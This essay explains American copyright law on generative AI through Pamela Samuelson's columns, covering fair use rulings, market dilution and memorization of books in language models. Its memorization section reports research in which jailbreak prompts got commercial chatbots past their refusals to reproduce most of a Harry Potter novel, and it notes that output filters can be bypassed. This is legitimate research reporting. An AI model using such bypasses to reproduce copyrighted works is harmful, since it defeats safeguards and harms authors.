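# Pamela Samuelson's "Legally Speaking" Columns on Generative AI and Copyright

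## The columns and the copyright rules they explain

Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, writes "Legally Speaking", a column about law for people who work in computing. It appears in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Since July 2023, Samuelson has used much of the column to discuss the American lawsuits over generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a prompt. Writers, artists, programmers and media companies filed these suits against developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mainly because the developers had copied their works without permission to build AI systems.

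ACM includes a subscription in its membership dues, and the magazine's July 2026 masthead gives the intended reader as "today's computing professional". Such a reader may know in detail how a neural network learns but not what a judge does with a complaint. The *Pamela Samuelson* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows that Samuelson argued in the magazine in May 1989 that copyright should not protect the look and feel of user interfaces. Since 2009 she has usually published there three times a year, in March, July and November. She wrote about fair use and digital data in 1994, mass digitization in 2014, and text and data mining in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so the issues were familiar to her when the AI lawsuits began. Each column fills only three or four printed pages, and in November 2025 she cut short a criticism of one judge's reasoning because of the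 word limit, she wrote.

### The columns in order

Seven columns between July 2023 and November 2025 deal with AI, six of them with copyright:

- July 2023, *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part I*: a suit by four anonymous programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot.
- November 2023, *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part II*: two suits against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the images it copied for training and the images its system produces.
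- March 2024, *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI*: what industry groups, AI companies, libraries and scholars replied when the federal agency that administers copyright asked for comments.
- July 2024, *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*: what the plaintiffs want courts to order if they win, from enormous damages to the destruction of AI models.
- March 2025, *California's AI Act Vetoed*: the governor's veto of a state bill on AI safety, which was not a copyright measure.
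- July 2025, *AI Authorship Revisited*: a return to the subject of her July 2020 column "AI authorship?", the status of works that a machine generates.
- November 2025, *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*: the first two rulings on whether training is fair use, in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta.

Samuelson's November 2024 column is about the free speech rights of social media platforms. Her March 2026 column, *Should Broadband Providers Be Liable for Subscribers' Infringements?*, discusses a case then before the Supreme Court. Her July 2026 column reports the Court's ruling for the broadband provider and briefly discusses what it means for AI developers.

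Samuelson discloses her stake in these arguments. In the March 2024 column, she says she is board president of the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, and that the Alliance had supported the AI developers' fair use defenses before the Copyright Office. She had also filed a comment with two colleagues, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman, listing difficulties with making developers disclose their training data. Of the roughly 10,000 comments the Office received, she read fewer than 100, mostly from people and organizations she already knew. In the July 2024 column, she called one developer's fair use defense "quite persuasive" while the case was still awaiting trial. Her explanations of the rules are standard law and reliable, but her predictions are those of a well-informed scholar who tends to favor fair use, and they need checking against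 later court decisions.

The columns can be checked against a growing number of lawsuits. Samuelson counted 16 copyright-related suits against generative AI developers in July 2024 and more than 40 in November 2025. In November 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, put the number of pending suits at more than one hundred. (Lemley has represented the developers in three of the cases, including Bartz and Kadrey, but had no clients as of July 2026.) The comparison is rough because Samuelson's 2025 figure covers suits filed in American courts and the later one covers suits still pending, but a sixfold rise in 28 months is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

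### What copyright protects and what fair use permits

Copyright protects original works of authorship, such as novels, photographs, songs, news articles and computer programs. It covers the expression in a work, such as the particular words of a novel, but leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The owner gets a set of exclusive rights. Samuelson writes in the November 2025 column that the most important one for AI is the right to control reproductions of the work in copies. A developer that downloads a book, stores it and uses it in a training run makes copies at several points, even if no person ever reads one. Another exclusive right covers derivative works, which are adaptations such as a translation or a film of a novel.

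Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. In the American AI cases, developers rely on the fair use exception. A fair use is not an infringement, so a developer that wins on this defense owes the copyright owner nothing for that use. Courts typically consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair.

1. The purpose of the use. A purpose different from that of the original work helps the defendant. A commercial purpose hurts, though usually less when the purpose is also a new one.
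2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels and paintings enjoy "thicker" protection than instruction manuals or computer programs. Samuelson notes that this factor rarely plays a significant role.
3. The amount taken. Copying a whole work generally weighs against fair use, but courts ask whether a defendant with a new purpose reasonably needed all of it.
4. The effect on the market for the work and on its value. The usual worry is substitution, where buyers take the copy in place of the original.

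There is no formula for combining the four fair use factors. A judge analyzes each factor and then weighs all four together, so two competent judges can agree on most of the factors and still disagree about the case, as happened in the Bartz and Kadrey rulings of June 2025.

Fair use depends heavily on whether the defendant had a *transformative purpose*, which Samuelson defines as a purpose different from that of the plaintiff's work. The idea became prominent through Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, a 1994 Supreme Court decision about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The parody had its own purpose because it borrowed from the song to comment on it critically. Samuelson connects this to the fourth factor, which concerns harm to the market. Someone who wanted to own the original song would be unlikely to buy the parody instead, so a new purpose is a reason to expect little market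 harm.

A different purpose is a reason to expect less market harm, but the harm can still occur. The parody in Campbell is also an easy example, because the audience has to recognize the original song to get the joke. A developer that trains a model on a gardening book isn't commenting on that book and could have used another. The training still has a different purpose under Samuelson's broad definition, since the author wrote to inform readers and the developer wants statistical patterns. The Court in Campbell did not have to decide how much that difference should count when the finished system can produce gardening books of its own.

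### What a court decides at each stage

Most of the early rulings in these cases don't decide which side wins, although news reports tend to treat every ruling as a win for one side. Samuelson uses some of her limited space to explain why these rulings decide much less than that. The passage on motions to dismiss in *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part I* is a good example of how she teaches.

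Samuelson begins with the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. It sets out the plaintiffs' legal theories and the core facts supporting them. If a court upholds even one theory, the plaintiffs may be eligible for a remedy such as damages or an injunction (an order to do something or to stop). The defendant can file an answer, which typically admits some allegations, denies others and raises defenses. Or it can move to dismiss, arguing that the complaint states no claim for which a court could grant the remedy. Samuelson explains that a judge ruling on such a motion accepts the plaintiffs' version of the facts for the time being, including any the defendant plans to contest later. She then returns to the case, in which GitHub and OpenAI had objected that the programmers identified no code of their own and no injury.

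Because of the order of presentation, a reader who reaches the companies' objections can already see that they challenge the complaint as written and that nobody has yet examined any evidence. A programmer might compare this to checking whether code compiles before checking whether it gives the right answer.

When courts decide a motion to dismiss, they take the facts stated in the complaint as true, but not bare legal conclusions, as the Supreme Court held in Ashcroft v. Iqbal in 2009. A complaint that only says the defendant broke the law can therefore be dismissed. It has to state facts that, if true, would satisfy each element of the claim. This is why it mattered that the companies called the programmers' claims speculative and conclusory, a phrase Samuelson reports without explaining.

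A claim that survives such a motion can still be dismissed later. In May 2023 the judge let the programmers' two main claims go forward, including one about the removal of copyright notices from their code. By July 2024 Samuelson was reporting that the judge had dismissed that claim with leave to amend, which means the programmers could file a revised complaint.

A case that gets past this stage moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. This can be the only way for authors to learn what a developer copied. The March 2024 column gives the example of the comedian Sarah Silverman, who inferred that OpenAI had trained on her book because ChatGPT could summarize it in detail. She could not be sure until OpenAI had to disclose its training data.

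After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it, without a trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute over the facts that matter and only the law remains to be applied. Fair use is often hard to decide this way because it depends so much on facts. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a suit over a legal research system that learned from Thomson Reuters' case summaries, the court at first denied both sides' requests for summary judgment, finding that infringement and fair use raised factual questions for a trial. In Bartz and Kadrey, by contrast, the judges ruled on fair use at this stage. Such a ruling goes further than the denial of a motion to dismiss because the judge has seen evidence, but it rests on the evidence those parties chose to submit. The judge in Kadrey ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm would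 often win.

### Three separate questions

Generative AI raises a separate question of copyright infringement at each of three stages. A developer copies works to train a model, the model is stored as a file of learned numbers, and users get outputs from it. The answers can differ, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating the three questions as one.

The first question is whether the copying of training data was lawful. That copying happens before any user types a prompt, and it is where fair use matters most. The responsible party may not be the company that built the model. Samuelson's July 2024 column notes that Stable Diffusion was trained on a dataset prepared by LAION, a German nonprofit, and that the dataset consists of links to images on the internet rather than the images themselves.

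In March 2024, Samuelson followed the Copyright Office in discussing two questions, one about training and one about outputs. Four months later, when she asked what a court could order a developer to destroy, she separately considered whether the model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. She thought then that models generally do not contain recognizable expression from the works, because training changes how the data is represented. On that view, the training might infringe even if the model did not. Courts had so far refused to hold a product unlawful merely because someone made an infringing copy while developing it.

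Lemley and Cooper consider the point much less settled. Researchers have since recovered verbatim or nearly verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some language models, which is evidence that the models' numbers encode those works in some form. The statute and the case law give little guidance. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy inside a model only where extracting the work is straightforward, and they think the answer may determine whether many language models are legal. A developer with a good defense for its training copies could still be liable if the model it distributes counts as another copy.

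The last question is whether an output infringes. To decide this, a court compares the output with the earlier work and looks for substantial similarity in the expression. Some plaintiffs have argued far more broadly that outputs are unlawful derivative works because they draw on data from the training works. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, took nearly the opposite position in its comment to the Copyright Office. It conceded that some outputs may closely resemble particular works, but said that any claim should then be against the user whose prompt produced the output, not the developer.

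The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addresses a separate question, whether anyone owns the output. It is one of several reports from the inquiry Samuelson described in March 2024. A short story generated by a chatbot might copy no one's work and still have no owner. A developer might also persuade a court that training on a novel was lawful, then lose a second claim because its chatbot reproduced a chapter for a user.

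## Whether training on copyrighted works is fair use

### The comparison with Google Books

Samuelson first took up the training question in July 2023, before any court had ruled on it. In a *Communications of the ACM* column about the coding assistant Copilot, she said the closest precedent was Authors Guild v. Google. Google had scanned millions of in-copyright books without permission so that people could search for a phrase and see which books contained it, with up to three short snippets from each. In 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was fair use. It found the purpose transformative because the searchable collection gave people greater access to information. It also found that Google had to copy whole books to index them, and that the snippets were unlikely to reduce sales.

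Samuelson compared Copilot's training on public code to Google Books' scanning of books, and the code Copilot suggests to the snippets Google Books displays. Since the court had approved both scans and snippets, she wrote that GitHub and OpenAI "would seem to have plausible fair use defenses". The point was hypothetical, because the programmers suing over Copilot had not accused anyone of copyright infringement.

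The comparison between scanning and training is strong because in both cases a computer processes the whole work and no reader receives it. Matthew Sag, the law professor who wrote to the Copyright Office with Samuelson, calls this "non-expressive use". He points out that courts had repeatedly found fair use where someone had to copy expression as an intermediate step but did not ordinarily pass it on to the public, as with search engines, plagiarism detectors and reverse engineering.

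The comparison between snippets and suggested code is weaker. Snippets help readers learn that a book exists and may be worth finding. Copilot's suggestion goes straight into the programmer's own file, and the programmer has no reason to look for anyone else's program. The Second Circuit also stressed that Google had designed its snippets not to compete with the books. A general-purpose model can generate whole books that compete with the ones in its training data without repeating a sentence from them. Google Books produced no new books, so the Second Circuit never had to decide whether such competition counts against fair use.

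### Bartz and Kadrey, factor by factor

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. Book authors had brought the cases, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, over the training of the Claude and Llama models. In *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*, Samuelson compares the two decisions on each of the four fair use factors, showing how much the judges agreed on.

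Judge Alsup in Bartz and Judge Chhabria in Kadrey both found the purpose of training highly transformative under the first fair use factor, but said this was not enough to decide the case.

The nature of the works counted against the companies because both judges thought Anthropic and Meta had chosen the books for their expressiveness. This finding conflicts with developers' usual argument that training doesn't exploit expression. OpenAI (2026) still makes that argument in its New York litigation, saying it used only "non-expressive aspects" of published works.

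Both judges accepted that copying entire books was reasonable for the companies' purposes. On the remaining issue of market harm, Judge Chhabria called the claim of lost sales a "clear loser", partly because Meta's output filters kept Llama from reproducing more than small pieces of a book. The Bartz plaintiffs had conceded that the training copies did not displace sales.

The authors in both cases also claimed the license fees the companies had not paid. Their economists pointed to an emerging market for training licenses. The companies' economists replied that no such market was feasible, because a developer would need millions of transactions and nobody could say how much any one book had added to a model. Neither judge chose between the experts, because both held that authors have no right to control this market.

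The judges had good reason to be wary of this claim. Any unlicensed use involves an unpaid fee, so if courts always counted that fee as harm, the fourth factor would favor the copyright owner in every case. Lawyers call this the circularity problem. The *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the RIAA, the record industry's trade group, in music publishers' suit against Anthropic, argues that a workable market for licensing music for training already exists, which removes the danger of circularity. This is only a partial answer, because existing deals show that licensing is practical for some works but don't prove that the law required a license. A developer may pay for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit.

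### Pirated books

Anthropic and Meta had both downloaded millions of books from pirate collections, and the judges disagreed about these downloads. Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's uses separately. He ruled that training was fair use, as was buying and scanning print books, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He found that all four factors weighed against Anthropic on the library, since the company should have bought the books. He also doubted that using a pirated copy immediately for training would excuse downloading it, calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

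Judge Chhabria rejected both the Kadrey plaintiffs' argument that piracy ruled out fair use and Meta's argument that it was irrelevant. He noted that the Supreme Court had twice suggested that fair use depends on whether the use is objectively fair, regardless of the user's good or bad faith. He found that, on the evidence before him, the source of the books did not "move the needle".

Much of this disagreement is about whether downloading books to build a library is a separate use from training on them. Downloading can share training's transformative purpose if it is one step in training, but if building a library is a separate use, its purpose is simply to have the books without paying. OpenAI argues that its downloading was "part of a single transformative use". The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs have asked the same court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed both by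 pirating books and by training on them. In another case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, warned that making fair use depend on where data came from would threaten beneficial uses.

Samuelson reports the split without taking a side. Anthropic's later settlement with the authors ended *Bartz* before an appeals court could review Judge Alsup's approach. The question also arises for sources other than pirate sites. Walter (2026), in *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It's Already Deciding*, notes that the news publishers suing OpenAI object to how it acquired articles from behind paywalls.

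### Market dilution

Meta won in Kadrey, but Judge Chhabria wrote that authors in other cases would often win if they made a different argument about market harm. The argument has several steps:

1. Copyright gives people an incentive to create, and the fourth factor protects that incentive by asking how a use affects the market for the original work.
2. A generative model lets one person produce a great many books in very little time.
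3. Some of these books compete for the same buyers as the books in the training data, even if they copy none of their expression.
4. Human authors therefore earn less, and some of them stop writing.
5. The model can do this because its developer trained it on the authors' expression, so the harm is an effect of the copying.

If all this holds, the harm counts against fair use and may outweigh even a highly transformative purpose. Judge Chhabria thought AI imitations might swamp the markets for romance novels, gardening books and news articles, but might not hurt the market for memoirs. He also expected new writers to struggle to find readers, though he thought famous writers' reputations would protect them.

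Samuelson objects that the theory has no precedent, rests on "one speculation after another", and treats competition from lawful works as a legal harm. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

Judge Chhabria admitted the lack of precedent and explained that courts had never faced a technology that could produce rival works so quickly. That is at least a reason not to treat the lack of precedent as a rejection. The underlying worry was also familiar by then, as Samuelson had reported in *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI* that copyright industry groups were complaining of unfair competition from AI outputs.

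The criticism that the judge was speculating is fair for his predictions about romance writers and gardeners, but not for the result in Kadrey. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had barely raised market dilution and offered no evidence of it. A later plaintiff could support the claim with sales figures.

Sales figures could not rebut the objection about lawful competition, because a genre such as romance is an idea that anyone may use. If a human writer reads fifty romances and then writes and publishes another, the earlier authors may lose readers but have no legal claim. Samuelson points out that the law generally encourages new works that don't infringe.

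Defenders of the dilution theory can best reply that the fair use question comes first. They can grant that the new novel is lawful and still ask whether a developer may copy the old novels for free to build the model that writes it. The statute refers to "the effect of the use upon the potential market", without limiting the kind of effect. The Copyright Office relied on that wording when it endorsed dilution in its May 2025 report on training, while admitting that this was uncharted territory. Judge Alsup had likened training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to competing books. Judge Chhabria replied that such teaching does not enable one person to produce countless books.

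Still, not every effect on the market can count against fair use. In Campbell, the rap parody case, the Supreme Court said that a parody which kills demand for a song by ridiculing it causes no harm that copyright recognizes. A defender of a broad reading of "effect" can distinguish that case because ridicule makes buyers lose interest in the song, while a rival novel satisfies a demand they already had.

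Causation may be a harder problem in practice. A developer could probably train a model on licensed and public-domain books to write passable romance novels. In that case, training on the plaintiffs' books would have caused only the difference between the novels that appeared and those that would have appeared anyway, and someone would have to measure that difference.

### The OpenAI litigation and the Justice Department

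The parties are now fighting over dilution in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Samuelson and Sprigman, her other co-author on the Copyright Office comment, prepared an amicus brief (advice to a court from non-parties) for that litigation. She is therefore an advocate as well as a commentator on training, which affects how much weight to give her November 2025 criticism of Judge Chhabria.

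The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the same case on September 1, argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that dilution is not a harm the law recognizes. The department relies on a rule that courts must examine each use separately. It says training shows nothing to the public, so it can't give anyone a substitute for a book or an article. It treats outputs as a different use and argues that an output that copies no protected expression may compete with the original but isn't a substitute in the legal sense.

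The department illustrates the point with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. By Judge Chhabria's logic, it says, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published. The example is good against the idea that learning from a work creates a debt, but weaker against an argument about scale, because Didion could write only as fast as one person can.

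The department also criticizes the Copyright Office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare" and says courts owe it no deference. The Office had cited the question in Campbell of what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. The department accepts that this question can matter, but only for competition that comes from the use in dispute and involves similar expression.

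Sag agrees with the department about dilution but thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a system that reliably writes very similar stories. He says it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the copying that made them possible. He would analyze the two uses separately but let a developer's conduct regarding outputs influence the judgment about training. That seems right, and it leaves the objection to dilution intact, because the Harry Potter stories reproduce protected expression, which a new romance novel need not do.

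The judge is free to ignore the filing. Parts of it are policy arguments, such as the claim that license fees would leave model training to the largest technology companies and would weaken national security. Three days later the authors moved for summary judgment. OpenAI's own motion calls dilution "not legally cognizable", meaning that a court should disregard it even if it happens. EFF takes the same view in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the dilution theory as unsettled. Samuelson had predicted a challenge to it on appeal. Kadrey is a weak precedent for either side because the judge's remarks on dilution were not necessary to his decision and his ruling covered only thirteen authors.

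### The Copyright Office and collective licensing

Samuelson's March 2024 column had advised the Copyright Office to be wary of taking sides on fair use. She found a thorough lack of consensus among the replies to its inquiry. Even the Motion Picture Association, which usually supports strong copyright, declined to say that all training infringes or that all of it is fair. Samuelson also argued that the answer depends on facts that the comments did not supply and that courts are better placed to examine. Fourteen months later the Office took a position on dilution anyway. She had a point about the facts, since a court can test with evidence how much AI novels reduce sales of human-written ones, and an agency reading comments mostly can't.

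The Office had also asked whether Congress should change how people license works for training. Under a collective license, one organization grants permission and collects payment for many owners. Under a compulsory license, the law permits the use for a fee, whether or not the owner agrees. RightsTech's *The Copyright Office Digs In On AI Licensing and Liability* (2023) reproduces the questions, which covered an antitrust exception for collective negotiation, a right for owners to opt out, and who would set and distribute royalties.

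Samuelson discussed licensing in July 2024, at the end of *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, but not in the March column. The Authors Guild favored a collective license. She doubted that a court could order one, because no existing organization had permission from all the affected owners. She took no position on whether Congress should create such a system, saying only that "getting the economics right would be no small task".

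Sag is more pessimistic. He argues that collective licensing works for music, where an organization such as ASCAP deals with millions of rights, but won't scale to the billions involved in training a leading model. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, thought developers would find a way to pay for books if they otherwise had to do without them. Both may be right about different material, since developers can sign contracts with a few hundred publishers but not with everyone who wrote a billion web pages. The Office's 2025 report recommended letting voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened.

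### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Samuelson also made her clearest prediction about a particular defendant in the July 2024 column, where she found Ross Intelligence's fair use defense "quite persuasive." Ross had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing product, and the courts rejected its defense.

The material was headnotes, short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross's system learned from these memos which passages suit which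 questions, then answered lawyers' queries with passages from a bank of about ten million opinions, which nobody owns.

In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reversed his 2023 view that fair use needed a trial. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that he ruled against Ross overall, finding that purpose and market harm favored Thomson Reuters and the two less important factors favored Ross. The Third Circuit appeals court affirmed on September 29, 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them "for a highly similar purpose" to compete directly. Ross had argued that training was a new purpose, but according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial ...* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" because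 training was only an intermediate step toward a rival research service.

The column contains a factual mistake as well as a failed prediction. Samuelson called Ross's product a "generative AI system", but the Third Circuit explicitly says it was not one. The product retrieved existing passages and generated no new text. Her mistake makes the case wrongly look like a direct test of generative AI.

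The result also complicates the comparison with Google Books. Ross's product was a search tool that led users to public documents and never showed them a headnote. Ross lost even though its product was technically much closer to Google Books than Copilot is. Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Judge Bibas barely explained why Google Books did not apply, beyond saying that Ross's search closely paralleled Westlaw's own. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for legal training data, the kind of harm that the judges in Bartz and Kadrey refused to count four months later.

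Reactions to the appeal follow the commentators' usual positions on copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the group whose board Samuelson led in 2024, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reaches the conclusion in its title. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test how far the decision extends almost immediately.

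The decision doesn't bind the courts in New York and California where OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have been defending themselves, but its reasoning could still be a problem for some developers. The Third Circuit considered the product that the training was for, whereas the Justice Department wants courts to judge training separately from the product. A general-purpose chatbot trained partly on novels has a very different purpose from any one novel, but a company that trains a news service on a competitor's articles, or a legal assistant on a competitor's summaries, is in a position much more like Ross's.

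## Memorized and regurgitated training data

A ruling that training is fair use covers the copies a developer makes during training. It doesn't settle what training data remains in the finished model, or the legal consequences when a user gets a training work back out of it. People often call all of this "memorization", but the legal arguments depend on separating three things.

Suppose a training set contains an obscure novel once and a popular poem thousands of times, because anthologies, school websites and blogs all reprint it. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to predict the next word a little better. The novel changes the weights very little. Afterwards the model may connect the hero's name with the title, but for any given page it gives similar probabilities to many different sentences. The poem moves the weights in the same direction thousands of times, until the model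 can predict each line from the one before with near certainty. The model has then *memorized* the poem, even if no one ever prompts it to reproduce it.

*Regurgitation* occurs when, for example, a user asks a model for verses about autumn and it outputs a poem memorized from its training data. The user may not know that someone else wrote it. A researcher who enters the poem's first line to see whether the model will produce the rest is attempting *extraction*. If the same attempt on a novel produces a different story, that suggests the model hasn't memorized the novel. This is weaker evidence than a successful extraction would be of memorization, because a better method might still recover the text.

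Regurgitation matters for whether an output infringes, while memorization matters for whether the model itself infringes. Extraction is the usual way to get evidence of memorization.

### The suits against Stability AI

Samuelson's November 2023 column discusses two suits, a class action by three visual artists, led by Sarah Andersen, and a suit by the photo agency Getty Images. Understanding AI's *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI* quotes Getty's allegation that Stability AI copied more than 12 million Getty photographs, with their captions and metadata.

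Stable Diffusion works with compressed versions of pictures. During training, software turns each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, adds random noise, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. The file that users download contains only the weights, not the compressed training pictures.

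The artists, by contrast, described the model as a complex collage tool that holds compressed copies of the training images and blends them, so that every output is a derivative work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed out that the artists had conceded in their complaint that no output was likely to be "a close match for any specific images in the training data".

The judge dismissed the claim about outputs in October 2023. According to Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024), the court found it implausible that every training image was under copyright or that every output relied on copyrighted ones. A month later, the judge in Kadrey called it "nonsensical" to say that Llama was a derivative work of the books it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper explain that such rulings rest on the rule that a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected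 expression in the original. Training on a work doesn't make the model similar to it. In August 2024, however, the Andersen judge let an amended complaint proceed, including the allegation that the model contains copies, which the artists still have to prove.

Their amended complaint quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, boasting in 2022 of compressing two billion images, 100 terabytes in all, into a file of two to four gigabytes. The boast helps the defense at least as much as the plaintiffs, because it works out to one or two bytes per image, and a byte is about enough for one letter. EFF put the figure below one byte.

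That is a good answer to the claim that the model stores all its training images, but it doesn't show that the model stores none, because a few images could take up far more space than the average. By Mostaque's numbers, the original images averaged about 50 kilobytes, so a four-gigabyte file could hold about 80,000 of them. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, acknowledge that researchers have used carefully designed prompts to obtain images that closely match particular copyrighted photographs.

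### How much of a book comes back out

By July 2024, Samuelson had taken a more qualified position than either side in Andersen. She wrote in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* that models don't generally contain recognizable expression, and that deployed models such as GPT-4 and Claude rarely produced exact or even substantially similar copies of training works. But she added that "determined users" could sometimes obtain content that a model had memorized.

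*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of these statements for books. The researchers studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. They moved through each book in steps, each time giving the model a passage of fifty tokens (words or parts of words) and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next fifty.

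Even a small probability of reproducing a passage can be strong evidence that the model memorized it. The model has to get every token right, so the individual probabilities multiply. At 90% per token, the chance of getting fifty tokens in a row right is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. But if there were just two equally likely choices for each token, the chance of matching the book by luck would be one in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. A distinctive passage that the model produces once in a thousand tries is therefore almost certainly memorized.

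On some books, Llama 3 and later versions showed about ten times as much memorization as the team's worst-case estimates. They then tried to recover a whole book. From a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. Lemley and Cooper report a 99.2% match with the reference text, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American English. From the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same model produced hundreds of pages almost verbatim. (Lemley was on the team, so these results went against the interests of a former client, Meta.)

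The procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel in Llama's training data by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The output named characters the researchers hadn't mentioned, but the story was different. The model had apparently retained some facts about the book but not its text. Two earlier Meta models, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, had also memorized much less of the Rowling and Orwell books than Llama 3.1 70B had. A general figure for how much AI memorizes therefore means little. Published estimates range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the extraction method.

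Commercial chatbots are harder to test because researchers can't see the weights and the company may block the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems from 2025 on fourteen books. They measured how much of each book the systems reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* follow, where a "jailbreak" is a prompt designed to get around a system's refusals.

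| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter was an extreme case. The output usually followed the original for at least part of the first chapter, then often diverged. Ahmed and colleagues call their results a loose lower bound on memorization and don't use them to rank the systems, because they tested each system with different settings. The results also don't show what later models from the same companies have memorized.

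Samuelson was right that determined users can extract memorized content, but some systems required less effort than "determined" suggests. Two of the four systems needed no jailbreak, and getting Gemini to continue a book typically cost less than a dollar. Her statement that close copies are rare in outputs is about ordinary use, so experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to extract copies can't refute it. The statement is plausible but largely untested, because researchers have seldom studied how often regurgitation happens, according to Lemley and Cooper.

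Samuelson's statement about what models contain needs the most narrowing. It may well be true of most works in most models, but it is wrong about *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B. Her reason, that training changes how the model represents the data, is also weak, because saving a song as an MP3 changes how a computer represents it and the file is still a copy.

*Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* reports a finding that Meta's output filters let through only small pieces of a book, which is consistent with the failed extraction of *Sandman Slim*. But a filter is separate software that checks text the model has already generated, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. The finding helps predict what users of a filtered service will see, but it isn't evidence about what the weights contain. Filters can also be bypassed, as Ahmed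 and colleagues did on all four commercial systems.

### Whether the model is a copy

Under the American statute, a copy is any physical object in which a work is fixed, by any technology, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. A disk holding a model's weights is a physical object, but no American court has decided the disputed question of whether a memorized book is fixed in it.

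Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, then the model has memorized the work and is a copy of it. In their view, this is true even if nobody can identify the particular weights involved, or if the model produces the text only some of the time. They compare the model to a probabilistic jukebox, which would still contain a record that it played on one visit and not the next. They do require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, since a model that samples at random has some tiny chance of producing any text.

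Lemley and Cooper accept the same technical account, but expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from a model. They compare the model with Microsoft Word, which can produce every Harry Potter book if someone types it in. On their test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because a few words reliably yield the rest, but it doesn't contain *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense. The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand reproduces a book, the same weights also produced the other 999 texts, and it would be strange to say that the model contains a copy of each of those too.

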